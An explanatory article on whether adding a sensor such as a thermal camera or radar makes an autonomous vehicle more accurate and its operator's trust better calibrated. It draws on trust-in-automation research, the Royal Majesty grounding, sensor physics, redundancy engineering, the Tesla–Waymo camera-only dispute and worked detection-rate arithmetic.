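# Adding Sensors to Make an Autonomous System's Decisions More Trustworthy

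## What an extra sensor can do for an autonomous system and for its operator

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within limits that people set, whereas ordinary automation only carries out a fixed sequence. Examples include self-driving cars, drones that plan their own routes, and some military ground vehicles. The software in such a system gets information about its surroundings only through sensors, such as cameras, microphones, satellite-navigation receivers, and instruments that send out laser pulses (lidar) or radio waves (radar) and measure the echo. If a sensor's output is wrong, the decision based on it is often wrong too, and the person depending on the system may have no way to notice.

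Engineers often respond by adding a sensor. Usually they pick one of a different modality, meaning one that detects a different physical signal, such as heat instead of visible light or radio waves instead of sound. The addition raises two questions: whether the system now makes fewer mistakes, and whether its users now have better grounds for deciding when to depend on it and when to step in. These questions are easily confused, but a new sensor can improve either one without improving the other.

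### From the signal to the operator's choice

One example is a small unmanned ground vehicle that carries a day camera and drives a route on its own. Its task is to report people to a remote operator, who sees only what the vehicle transmits. Someone has proposed adding a thermal camera, which forms an image from the heat that objects give off, or a radar.

Light reflected from a person standing by the track enters the camera's lens, and a chip converts it into a grid of numbers, called the signal. Detection software scores each region of the grid for how strongly it resembles a person, and registers a detection where the score passes a threshold that the designers chose. Other software turns the detection into a decision, such as stopping the vehicle and sending the operator a report with a still picture. The operator then accepts the report, or overrides it and orders the vehicle on. The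 operator can also override the system when it has reported nothing, by stopping the vehicle. The Defense Science Board, a panel of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, used a similar division in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which sorted the technologies behind autonomous systems under the headings Sense, Think/Decide, Act and Team.

A problem at the start of this chain affects every later step. If fog obscures the image, the detector finds nothing to score, no report goes out, and the operator's screen looks the same as when the track is empty.

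A detector can miss a person who is there or raise a false alarm when no one is. Lowering its threshold catches more of the faint, half-hidden people but also mistakes more fence posts for people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle examines 1,000 scenes, 20 of which contain a person. If the detector misses 10% of the people and raises a false alarm in 5% of the empty scenes, it reports 18 real people and 49 false alarms. The software has classified 949 of the 1,000 scenes correctly, but nearly three in four of the 67 reports the operator received were wrong.

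Nothing on the operator's screen showed that the system had missed two people. An operator can identify a false alarm by opening the picture, but learns of a miss only by accident, such as by meeting the person later. The operator's day-to-day experience is therefore a poor guide to how good the system is.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how reliable the system actually is in given conditions. Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the system, and it can be well or badly founded. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little, defines trust more precisely as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review distinguishes this attitude from the behaviour that may follow from it. For example,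 an operator can trust the vehicle's reports and still skip one for lack of time.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Lee and See describe how people with too much trust depend on automation for things it cannot do, while people with too little (which they call "distrust") turn down help they could have used. They mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of having them.

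An operator can judge a system's average performance correctly and still trust it too much or too little at a given time. Suppose the day camera finds 90 of every 100 people at noon and 40 of every 100 at dusk, and the vehicle meets equally many at each. An operator who believes it finds about 65 in 100 is right on average but trusts it too little at noon and too much at dusk. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large fall in capability produces only a small fall in trust.

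"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" advises designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." This is awkward for anyone selling a sensor upgrade, because the upgrade has worked if it shows the operator that the camera is nearly useless at dusk and the operator depends on the camera less from then on.

### Accuracy, fault-finding and evidence

The obvious benefit of another sensor is accuracy. After dark, a day camera's image is almost black, but a thermal camera can still detect a warm body, so software that uses both should miss fewer people. Combining readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision is called sensor fusion. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats each reading as uncertain evidence about the true state of the world. Fusion merges the readings into a probability estimate that, under suitable assumptions, is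 more precise than any single source could support.

Fusing data from several sensors requires more advanced algorithms and makes the whole system more complex, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of sensing for self-driving vehicles. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, warns that more complex hardware has more ways to fail, and that complexity makes a system harder to understand and its behaviour harder to predict. Lee and See think a simpler, less capable machine could sometimes be the better choice because its users understand it, but they leave the size of that trade-off as a question for research.

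A second sensor can also reveal that the first is blind or broken. A function that detects this and gives a warning or slows the system is called degradation detection. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had a second sensor but no such function. On its way from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, its GPS receiver stopped using satellite positions and fell back on dead reckoning, an estimate from heading and speed that ignores wind and current. The autopilot went on steering by that estimate, and the central console on the bridge looked the same as before. On 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

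The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, an older radio-navigation system with transmitters on shore, which investigators expected to be reasonably accurate in those waters. The autopilot did not compare the Loran position with the GPS position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the autopilot's manufacturer, that an automatic comparison that triggered an alarm might have prevented the accident. The officer on watch did not compare the positions either. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, he testified that he considered Loran a backup and did not routinely use it to verify the GPS. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first among the probable causes.

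The sensor that mattered was already aboard, so this is not necessarily an argument for more sensors. The GPS receiver's output also included a marker for whether its position data were valid, but the autopilot did not read it. Reading that marker could have exposed the failure without a second receiver.

The last benefit is evidence that the operator can examine directly. If a report includes the day and thermal pictures side by side, the operator can look for a warm shape where the software has marked a person. If it gives only a confidence figure, such as 87%, the operator can believe or disbelieve it but cannot check it. Lee and See recommend showing operators a system's intermediate results in a form they can understand, and a second picture is a very simple way to do this.

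Fault-finding and evidence can both improve trust without improving accuracy. Suppose a small light sensor on the vehicle triggers a warning when the scene is too dark for the camera. The detector still misses 60 of every 100 people at dusk, but the operator now knows when a lack of detections is weak evidence that nobody is there, and can send someone to look or wait for daylight.

Studies that Lee and See review give some experimental support for this. In one, by Wickens and colleagues, pilots used an only partly reliable display that predicted aircraft movements. Knowing about the unreliability helped them adjust their trust to match it and divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. In another, by Masalonis, training had a similar effect on air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids that were more reliable in some situations than in others. Neither effect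 required a better aid. However, both studies concern what people knew about a machine, not which sensors it carried, so they make it plausible that a sensor conveying the same knowledge would help but don't show how reliably it would convey it.

Evidence can also mislead. Lee and See cite target-detection work by Yeh and Wickens in which more realistic images raised people's trust and their reliance on the machine's cues. A sharp thermal image could do the same even when the detection is wrong. Extra evidence takes time to weigh, too. According to the U.S. Air Force study, people combine a system's advice with their own understanding of the situation, so a decision aid can slow the decision, and bad advice does a lot to lead them astray.

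### Complementary and redundant sensors

The size of each benefit depends on how the new sensor relates to the sensors already aboard. Complementary sensors each supply information that the others lack. A day camera shows shape and colour, a radar measures distance and speed, and neither does the other's job well. Redundant sensors can each do the same job alone, so the system keeps that function if one fails. The two receivers on the *Royal Majesty* were redundant in this sense, because either could have supplied the ship's position.

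The distinction matters for fault-finding in particular. Sensors that measure nothing in common cannot contradict each other, so a system that hopes to catch a bad reading by comparison needs some overlap between them. (Even then, two conflicting readings do not by themselves settle which one is bad.)

Most real sensor pairs are partly redundant and partly complementary. At midday a thermal camera and a day camera can both find a person, so the vehicle could lose either one; at midnight only the thermal camera is useful. Cassel and colleagues called this incomplete multisensor redundancy in a 2020 paper on automated vehicles. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) builds on this idea to argue that engineers should judge redundancy more by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers than by the number of sensors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that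 sensors drift with age and sometimes drop out. A second identical day camera protects the vehicle when that happens, but not in fog, which blinds both cameras at once. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. The degree to which two sensing channels err on the same cases is their error correlation, and much of a second sensor's value depends on keeping it low.

### What the Defense Science Board named as barriers to trust

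Adding sensors cannot address every obstacle to well-founded trust. The Defense Science Board listed six characteristics of human-machine teams that can undermine the competence and reliability designers build into a system. The list is a panel's judgement and includes no measurements of how much each item matters, so it works better as a checklist than as a ranking.

An added sensor most directly addresses "Lack of self- or environmental awareness by the machine". The board's examples include battery level, icing on a wing, jammed communications, and operation outside the machine's design limits. The board wanted the machine to adapt to such changes as well as detect them. A sensor can also help with "Low observability, predictability, directability, and auditability", which concerns whether people can see what the machine is doing, anticipate it, intervene, and reconstruct its reasoning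 afterwards. A stored thermal recording helps with the reconstruction, but it doesn't help an operator who cannot stop the vehicle in time.

The board also named "Low mutual understanding of common goals", and pointed to airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was abandoning the landing. More sensors would not have resolved that conflict. The board listed "Systems that learn" because initial tests stop being a reliable guide to a machine that changes with experience. An extra sensor either leaves that problem unchanged or adds to it by giving the machine more to learn from. Another picture on an already crowded screen may well worsen the problem the board called "Ineffective interfaces".

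That leaves "Lack of human-analog sensing and thinking by the machine". The board meant that a machine may have different sensors and data sources from its human teammates, and so may make different assumptions about the same situation. Its algorithms may also reach a conclusion in a way no person would. The choice between the thermal camera and the radar matters here, because a person in a thermal picture still looks more or less like a person, while a radar return is a dot with a distance and a speed attached. If the radar correctly picks up someone behind thin foliage where the day camera shows only leaves, the vehicle has become more accurate, but the operator sees a report that seems to contradict the one readable picture on the screen.

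## Deciding which sensor to add, and whether to add one

A new sensor helps only with errors whose causes do not also affect that sensor, so the decision should start with a list of the current system's errors, sorted by cause.

Compiling that list takes work, because the operator's screen doesn't show when the vehicle has missed someone. Engineers can place volunteers at known positions along a track, drive the route at different hours and in different weather, and compare the detections with the positions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they collect 100 misses this way, look at the recorded picture for each, and write down the main cause.

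| Cause | Misses out of 100 | What the recorded picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 45 | An almost black image |
| Occlusion | 15 | Leaves, a wall or a truck hiding most of the person |
| Range | 12 | A person only a few pixels tall |
| Fog | 10 | A pale grey image with no outlines |
| Glare | 8 | Low sun or headlights washing out the scene |
| Unfamiliar object | 6 | A clear view of someone crouching under a poncho |
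| Dust | 4 | A brown haze behind another vehicle |

Unlike the other misses, the six people under ponchos were missed because of the software, not the camera. Its training examples included nobody who looked like that, and better training data might fix this for much less than the price of a sensor. Some misses have two causes, such as distance and dusk, and removing one may not be enough to find the person.

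Before counting errors, the team has to decide which ones belong on the list. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that a sensing failure matters only if it would stop the vehicle from complying with a safety model, a set of checkable rules for safe driving. Weast worked for Intel and for Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. This test suits collision avoidance, but the example vehicle also has to report people. The operator may want to know about someone who is 200 metres away and walking off, even though that person poses no collision risk.

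### What each kind of sensor measures, and what defeats it

A visible-light camera measures the light that objects reflect. Its fine detail and colour let software distinguish a person from a post. It is a passive sensor, so it needs light from another source, and it also needs contrast. Suppose each pixel collects about 100 photons from a patch of tarmac and 90 from a dark coat in front of it. Photon counts vary randomly by roughly their square root, here about 10, so the difference between the coat and the tarmac is no larger than the noise. In light 100 times brighter, the counts are 10,000 and 9,000 and the noise is about 100, so the difference is ten times the noise. Software can reduce the noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels and successive frames, which helps most with large, close objects.

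A thermal camera measures infrared radiation with wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, which everything at ordinary temperatures emits. It needs no lamp and headlights barely affect it, but it relies on temperature differences. On a hot afternoon the ground can be as warm as a person's clothing, and around dawn and dusk, objects that warm and cool at different rates are at times the same temperature. Window glass blocks these wavelengths, and dense fog and heavy rain weaken the signal. Thermal images show no colour or print, and affordable thermal cameras have far fewer pixels than a cheap day camera, so a person is recognisable only at shorter range.

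Lidar times the echo of its laser pulses. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Many such measurements make a three-dimensional map. Lidar supplies its own light and works in darkness, but rain, snow, fog and airborne dust can scatter the pulses and shorten its range, according to SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*, an explainer on the robotaxi company Waymo. Even so, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has shown a recording from a Phoenix dust storm in which the lidar clearly registered a pedestrian while the camera picked up almost nothing. The lidar could have missed the pedestrian if the dust had been thicker or the pedestrian farther away.

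Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much more easily. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. The shift is twice the object's speed multiplied by the radar's frequency and divided by the speed of light. For a 77-gigahertz automotive radar and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, that is about 770 hertz, which is easy to separate from the echo of the ground. The echo from someone standing still doesn't differ from the ground's in this way. Radar also measures shape poorly, so a person and a small metal sign may look much alike.

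Microphones measure changes in air pressure and can pick up things that are out of sight. Waymo's newest vehicles carry external audio receivers to help detect sirens and railway-crossing signals, SlashGear reports. Wind and the vehicle's own motors drown out faint sounds, and a microphone can't detect a person who is silent. Ultrasonic sensors emit pulses of high-pitched sound and time the echo, usually over a few metres.

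A satellite positioning receiver computes its own position by timing signals from at least four satellites, and measures nothing about its surroundings. On the example vehicle, it would put a reported person on a map or show that the vehicle had left its route, but it would not detect people. It can fail in tunnels, near tall buildings, under dense trees, or when jammed.

| Modality | Darkness | Glare | Dense fog | Thick dust | Person behind an obstacle | Other weakness |
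|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day camera | Fails without lamps | Often fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Low contrast |
| Thermal camera | Works | Mostly works | Weakened, may fail | Weakened | Fails | Background as warm as the person |
| Lidar | Works | Mostly works | Weakened, may fail | Weakened, may fail | Fails | Few echoes from small, distant objects |
| Radar | Works | Works | Mostly works | Mostly works | Sometimes works through thin cover | Coarse shape, motionless people |
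| Microphones | Work | Work | Work | Work | Sometimes work | Quiet people, wind, motor noise |
| Satellite positioning | Works | Works | Works | Works | Gives own position only | Jamming, blocked sky |

These entries are a rough guide for choosing what to test. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* makes a similar comparison with numbers, assuming that in fog a camera keeps 45% of its clear-day performance, a lidar 60% and a radar 90%. These values were chosen to demonstrate the method and were not measured. The paper also assumes that a camera keeps 70% at night in a city, which would be very optimistic for an unlit track.

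### A thermal camera or a radar for the example vehicle

The table and the list of misses together give a first estimate, which favors a radar over a thermal camera. A thermal camera could help with darkness and glare, which account for 53 of the 100 misses, and perhaps with some of the misses in dust and light fog. A radar could help with darkness, glare, fog and dust, which account for 67 misses, and with a few misses of people behind thin foliage.

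The count doesn't distinguish moving people from still ones. Suppose the team's notes show that 40 of the 67 people were standing or sitting still. That leaves 27 whom a radar could separate from the ground by their speed. A good imaging radar might find some of the others, but the designers shouldn't rely on it. A thermal camera can detect people whether or not they are moving, so its figure stays at 53. Both figures are upper limits, since neither sensor will find every person it could in principle detect.

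False alarms are another reason to choose the thermal camera over radar. In the earlier example, 49 of the operator's 67 reports were false, many of them caused by fence posts. A post is usually about as warm as its surroundings, so a thermal image would help the software discard the detection. Radar would confirm that something was there if the post was metal, because metal reflects radio waves well. But the thermal camera would add false alarms from sheep, deer, and rocks that hold the day's heat.

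The operator can also understand a thermal image with little training. The thermal camera is the better choice for this vehicle, which mainly misses people in the dark. A vehicle that patrols a foggy coast or follows others along a dusty road would miss different things and probably need a different sensor. The choice could also change for the same vehicle in a desert summer, when the ground stays warm well into the evening.

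Before buying either sensor, the team can borrow one of each, mount them beside the day camera, and repeat the staged runs without letting the new sensors affect any decisions. The team could then use the recordings to replace the upper limits with counts. Neither sensor is likely to help much with the 12 people who were too far away or the six under ponchos, which can also hide body heat.

### Incomplete redundancy

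The day camera and the thermal camera would be incompletely redundant, because their abilities overlap only in part. Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with channels that each do the whole job. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, propose that engineers make each sensor responsible for a defined subset of the information, the part it contributes.

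The paper deals with cars that have no human fallback. If a sensor fails in a car with driver assistance, the system can switch itself off because the driver takes over. A highly automated car has nobody to take over, so the engineers have to show in advance that the remaining sensors would be enough if one failed. The example vehicle's operator is far away and sees only what the vehicle transmits, so it is closer to the highly automated car.

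The team can list what information would remain after each possible sensor loss. If the day camera fails at noon, the thermal camera can still show that someone is there, where they are and roughly what they are doing, but not the colour of their clothes. A radar would still give the distance and speed of something that may or may not be a person. Whether the remaining information is enough depends on the task. The thermal image is enough for an operator who wants to find anyone at all, but not for one who has to distinguish a road worker in an orange vest from a stranger.

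The remaining capability also changes with the weather. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish project behind the paper, describes handling this with a contract for each sensor that states what the sensor guarantees and under which assumptions. A contract for the day camera might guarantee detection of a standing adult at 40 metres, assuming daylight and clear air. When the assumptions no longer hold, the software has to report the reduced capability to the part that makes decisions. Warg acknowledges that the project found no complete solution for dividing safety requirements among partly overlapping sensors. Cassel and colleagues likewise offer definitions and questions more than a finished calculation.

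Engineers also build parallel paths for a single function. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running several algorithms on different sensors so that "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian", and also saw this as a way to keep the requirement on each component reasonable. The argument depends on the paths missing different pedestrians, which a second type of sensor makes more likely but does not guarantee.

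### What a new sensor costs

Purchase prices have fallen, at least for cars. *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (Potter, October 2026) reports that the carmaker Rivian puts lidar at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle. *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), from the trade site Electrek, gives a secondhand figure of close to $60,000 for Waymo's whole vehicle, including sensors and driving system, which would make Tesla's cars about $20,000 cheaper. These companies buy in larger volumes than the makers of a small ground vehicle do.

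A better sensor can also replace several others. Between its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, Waymo went from 29 cameras to 13 and from five lidars to four, while keeping six radars. The company says the new cameras outperform the old set.

The sensor itself may be the smaller part of the cost of adding one. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由* (2026) reports a talk at the chip design conference Hot Chips by Daniel Rosenband, who leads Waymo's work on computing hardware. He said that cameras alone are the cheapest option, and that adding lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensors brings mounting and wiring costs, extra weight, and more parts that can fail. Waymo still judged several types of sensor worth using.

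Power matters more on a small battery vehicle than on a car. If the vehicle draws 100 watts on average and a sensor with its processing adds 15, battery life falls by about 13%. These figures are invented, and the real ones have to come from the data sheets and a test drive.

A new sensor also adds computing load and delay. Dolgov says each of Waymo's sensor types has its own encoder, a neural network that converts raw readings into a form the rest of the software can combine. A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, 16 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 157 megabits a second before compression, and the vehicle has to process all of it on board or discard some. Many thermal cameras run at only nine frames a second. At 3 metres per second, the vehicle covers 33 centimetres between frames, and software that waits for a fresh frame from both cameras can decide only as often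 as the slower camera delivers one. The radio link to the operator also has to carry a second picture.

Software that learns from examples also needs labelled examples from the new sensor. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* quotes an interviewee who describes how requirements on the sensors lead to requirements on the data, calibration accuracy and annotation precision. People can label thermal images by drawing boxes around the figures they see. Radar data are much harder to label by eye, so annotators usually consult a camera picture taken at the same moment. That picture is useless in darkness and fog, where the radar matters most. To label radar data from those conditions, the team would have to stage scenes with volunteers carrying position trackers. Every added sensor also needs cleaning and recalibration in service.

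Validation, or showing that the finished system is good enough, can take more work than everything else. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) cites an earlier estimate that proving an automated car better than human drivers by direct measurement takes hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres. Redundancy could greatly reduce that driving if engineers could test each sensor's channel to a modest standard and infer a much higher one for the combination. Berk (2017) studied a simplified system that fails only when more than half of its sensors err, and found that measuring its reliability by test driving is feasible if the errors are only weakly dependent on each other. The 2021 paper, which adds preliminary experiments, concludes that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem. Berk's condition is hard to confirm because showing that errors are only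 weakly dependent itself takes a lot of test data, including data from bad weather.

### Letting cost decide only among safe designs

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, published in November 2026, proposes a procedure that prevents a team from giving up even a little safety to save a lot of money. Each candidate design must first pass a safety gate, and the procedure then ranks only the passing designs by cost.

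The gate has two parts. The first checks whether the vehicle as a whole keeps each capability it needs, such as measuring distance, under every assumed fault and operating condition. The second repeats the check for sensing in each of four directions, because a vehicle with excellent rear sensors can still have a gap in front. The paper's reference design, which had 18 parts, eight of them sensors, passed the first check but failed the second in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of things ahead in fog after the radars had failed.

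The design passed once the vehicle only had to come to a safe stop after losing its cameras, lidars or radars, instead of continuing to drive with reduced ability. Similarly, the example vehicle needs less backup if it may stop and call the operator when its day camera fails than if it must finish the route. However, the paper's cost model leaves out the interrupted missions and recovery that come with frequent stops.

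The next step was to look for savings. Deleting parts saved almost nothing, because only the rear camera could be removed. Turning a sensor to face another way, or moving part of its job to another sensor of the same kind, allowed many more options. The best candidate gave part of the rear lidar's job to the front lidar and removed the rear unit, cutting lifetime cost by 5.55%. It still saved money under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions tested, though only about 0.75% in the least favourable one.

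All the inputs were synthetic, including the sensor performance and the prices, so the 5.55% is not a forecast for any real vehicle. The useful parts are the order of the steps and the finding that rearranging sensors worked better than deleting them, which suggests that a team should check whether it can move a sensor before buying another.

### Alternatives to a new sensor

Some of the causes on the list have cheaper remedies than a new sensor. Occlusion and glare caused 23 of the 100 misses, and a second look from another angle can reveal a person behind a truck or move the sun out of the picture. Deciding when to look again is difficult because the software gets no signal when it misses someone. The vehicle could stop for a second look wherever the picture shows a large obstacle or a washed-out patch, but each stop would take time. In darkness or fog, a second look with the same camera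 mostly repeats the first.

The existing data may also contain information that the software doesn't use. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) proposes running different types of vision algorithm in parallel on camera images. One can recognise objects by appearance, while another reconstructs the shape of the scene from how the image shifts as the vehicle moves. The second can detect a person-sized object on the track without having seen a poncho in training. According to the paper, the two algorithms are no longer redundant if one uses the other's output as its starting point, and they will probably share a video feed, so a camera failure would disable both.

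Narrowing the operating conditions can eliminate a cause of misses. If the vehicle works only in daylight, it avoids the 45 misses in darkness but can no longer patrol at night. It also needs a reliable way to detect when the light is too poor. A clock is a crude way to do this, because a forest or a storm can make it dark during the day.

A vehicle that drives more slowly can avoid collisions with weaker sensors. *A Strategy for Assessing Safe Use of Sensors in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Johansson, Alissa and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the sensor system assess its current capability and that the vehicle slow down or keep larger distances when that capability is lower. Stopping distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. With one second of reaction time and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a vehicle moving at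 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop, and one moving at 2 metres per second needs 3. If the camera finds people only within 5 metres at dusk, the faster vehicle may hit someone and the slower one should not. Halving the speed also lets the camera double its exposure time, and so gather twice the light, with the same motion blur. Slowing down doesn't help much with reporting people 50 metres away.

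A human check works well against false alarms but badly against misses. Of the 1,000 scenes in the earlier example, 933 produced no report, and two of those contained a person. If the vehicle sent the operator one in 20 of the scenes with no report, the operator would look at about 47 more pictures and have a 5% chance of seeing each missed person. Over months, this sample would give a useful estimate of the miss rate, but it could not replace detection, and in darkness the operator would be looking at the same black image as the vehicle.

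For the example vehicle, these measures could deal with glare, some occlusion and the ponchos. The team would still have to choose between adding a thermal camera and running the vehicle only in daytime.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

The car industry has argued about the same choice for years. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was dropping radar from new cars and relying on cameras and neural networks. It dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022 and has never sold a car with lidar. According to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post, the chief executive rejected warnings from a significant number of his engineers. Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, use only cameras.

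Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. In August 2025 he gave a different reason for opposing it, in reply to Uber's chief executive, who favoured combining cameras, radar and lidar. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," he wrote, in a post quoted by Teslarati. He asked which sensor the system should follow when they disagree, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

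Musk's objection has some force. A coarse radar can report an overpass as an obstacle, and a car that brakes for it endangers the driver behind. If the software handles such conflicts badly, removing the radar may well make the car safer. But when sensors disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong. If it is the camera, a car without radar makes the same error and has no second reading to contradict it. The objection is therefore strongest against a poor second sensor or a poor method of combining readings.

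Musk's supporting example does not hold up. He said contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying customers yet. Waymo later offered freeway rides.

At a 2026 event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Waymo's Dolgov accepted that people drive with their eyes and that cameras are a reasonable choice for roughly matching human performance or for building a driver-assistance product. But for a car that should be far safer than a human driver, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He also said that more sensors add complexity, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) records.

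He reasons that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, so a technology that improves fastest at first may still stop short of what a driverless car needs. He described the different types of sensor as "not backups to each other", because combining them gives a better picture than any one alone. In one of his examples, however, they did serve as backups. A tree branch stuck to a Waymo car, the wipers could not remove it, and the car used its other sensors to return to the depot.

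Dolgov's recordings show that lidar can register people whom a camera image barely shows. But Waymo selected the recordings, and they do not establish how often such scenes occur or what the best camera-only software would find in the same images. The predicted plateau is also a forecast about systems that are still improving. Waymo's commitment to lidar and radar has been less absolute at times. In August, Mathews (2025) reported in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that the company considered them the safest basis for a robotaxi service at scale, at least for now.

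Outside critics have commercial interests too. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, told The Verge in October 2026 that Tesla had no technical justification for dropping radar, according to Playtech.ro's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. He is now product chief at General Motors, which plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in a car due in 2028.

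On 3 October 2026 Musk announced that Tesla's Austin robotaxis would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10. He said the main remaining problem was avoiding animals that are hard to see after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". The service had run until midnight when it opened, so Tesla had shortened its hours and was extending them again.

A grey kitten on grey tarmac is the low-contrast case from the photon example, with a very small target. Musk says visible-light cameras work very well in the dark when the software uses photon counts directly. Using raw counts avoids the information loss of ordinary image processing, but it cannot add photons that never reached the lens. Musk's remark that Robotaxi still struggles to see pets is good evidence that Tesla does not yet trust its cameras with this task late at night, but weaker evidence that better software could never do it. Lidar does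 not depend on street lighting, and Waymo's cars run around the clock, as Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* notes, but a cat still died under one of them.

### What accident data can show about sensors

Waymo has the stronger safety record by a wide margin. Company figures reported by SlashGear show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

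Tesla has far fewer driverless miles to judge by. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* puts its total at 380,000 and Waymo's at 220 million. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, an invented rate. A robotaxi five times worse than that would still have about a 68% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety. Electrek reads Tesla's own data as showing about three times the human crash rate, even with safety monitors aboard. That figure includes all crashes, which are more frequent than serious-injury crashes, but it still comes from a small fleet in a few places.

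Even with equal mileage, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the sensors. The two companies also differ in software, training data, routes, speeds and hours, all of which affect crash rates. Sensors also do not prevent errors of judgement. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company halted freeway service across the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Those cars carried all three kinds of sensor, and Waymo filed two recalls to change how its system handles closed lanes and manual traffic control.

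Similar Teslas drove with and without radar, and Musk says safety improved after the company removed it. Because the software was changing over the same period, we cannot tell from that improvement what the radar contributed.

A fairer test would measure how much each fleet's crash rate rises in darkness or fog, relative to the rise for human drivers on the same roads. Differences in general software quality would then matter less, because they affect the clear-weather rate too. US regulators are already investigating crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility, which is more relevant here than any overall crash rate. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., so they produce no crash data for the rest of the night, when it is most needed.

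## Calculating how much reliability a second sensor buys

A team can calculate what one sensor contributes from how often each sensor errs and how often two sensors err on the same object. It cannot isolate that contribution from crash records.

Suppose the example vehicle carries a day camera and a thermal camera, each with its own detection software. Each detector finds 95% of people and raises a false alarm on 5% of other objects, such as posts, bushes and sheep. One object in 100 is a person. These figures are invented, and the two detectors have the same error rates to keep the arithmetic simple.

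Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are people. One detector alone finds 95 of them and raises 495 false alarms (5% of the other 9,900 objects). The operator receives 590 alarms, of which 95, or 16%, are right.

The figure is so low because of the base rate, the share of objects the vehicle passes that are people. If one object in 10 were a person, the same detector's alarms would be right 68% of the time. If it were one in 1,000, they would be right 2% of the time. When a vehicle moves from a busy depot to an empty forest road, its alarms are less likely to be right, even though its sensors are the same.

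### Requiring both detectors, or only one

Assume for now that the two detectors err independently, so that a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss the same person. The probabilities then multiply. Both detectors find a given person 95% × 95% = 90.25% of the time, both miss that person 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time, and exactly one finds the person in the remaining 9.5% of cases. The same multiplication for the other objects gives this breakdown of the 10,000:

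| Detectors that raise an alarm | People | Other objects | Share who are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90.25 | 24.75 | 78% |
| Only one | 9.5 | 940.5 | 1% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 8,934.75 | 0.003% |

If the vehicle reports a person only when both detectors raise an alarm, the operator gets 115 alarms, and 78% of them are correct. But the vehicle detects 90% of people instead of 95%, so it misses almost twice as many as with one detector. If an alarm from either detector is enough, misses fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the operator gets 1,065 alarms, and only 9% are correct.

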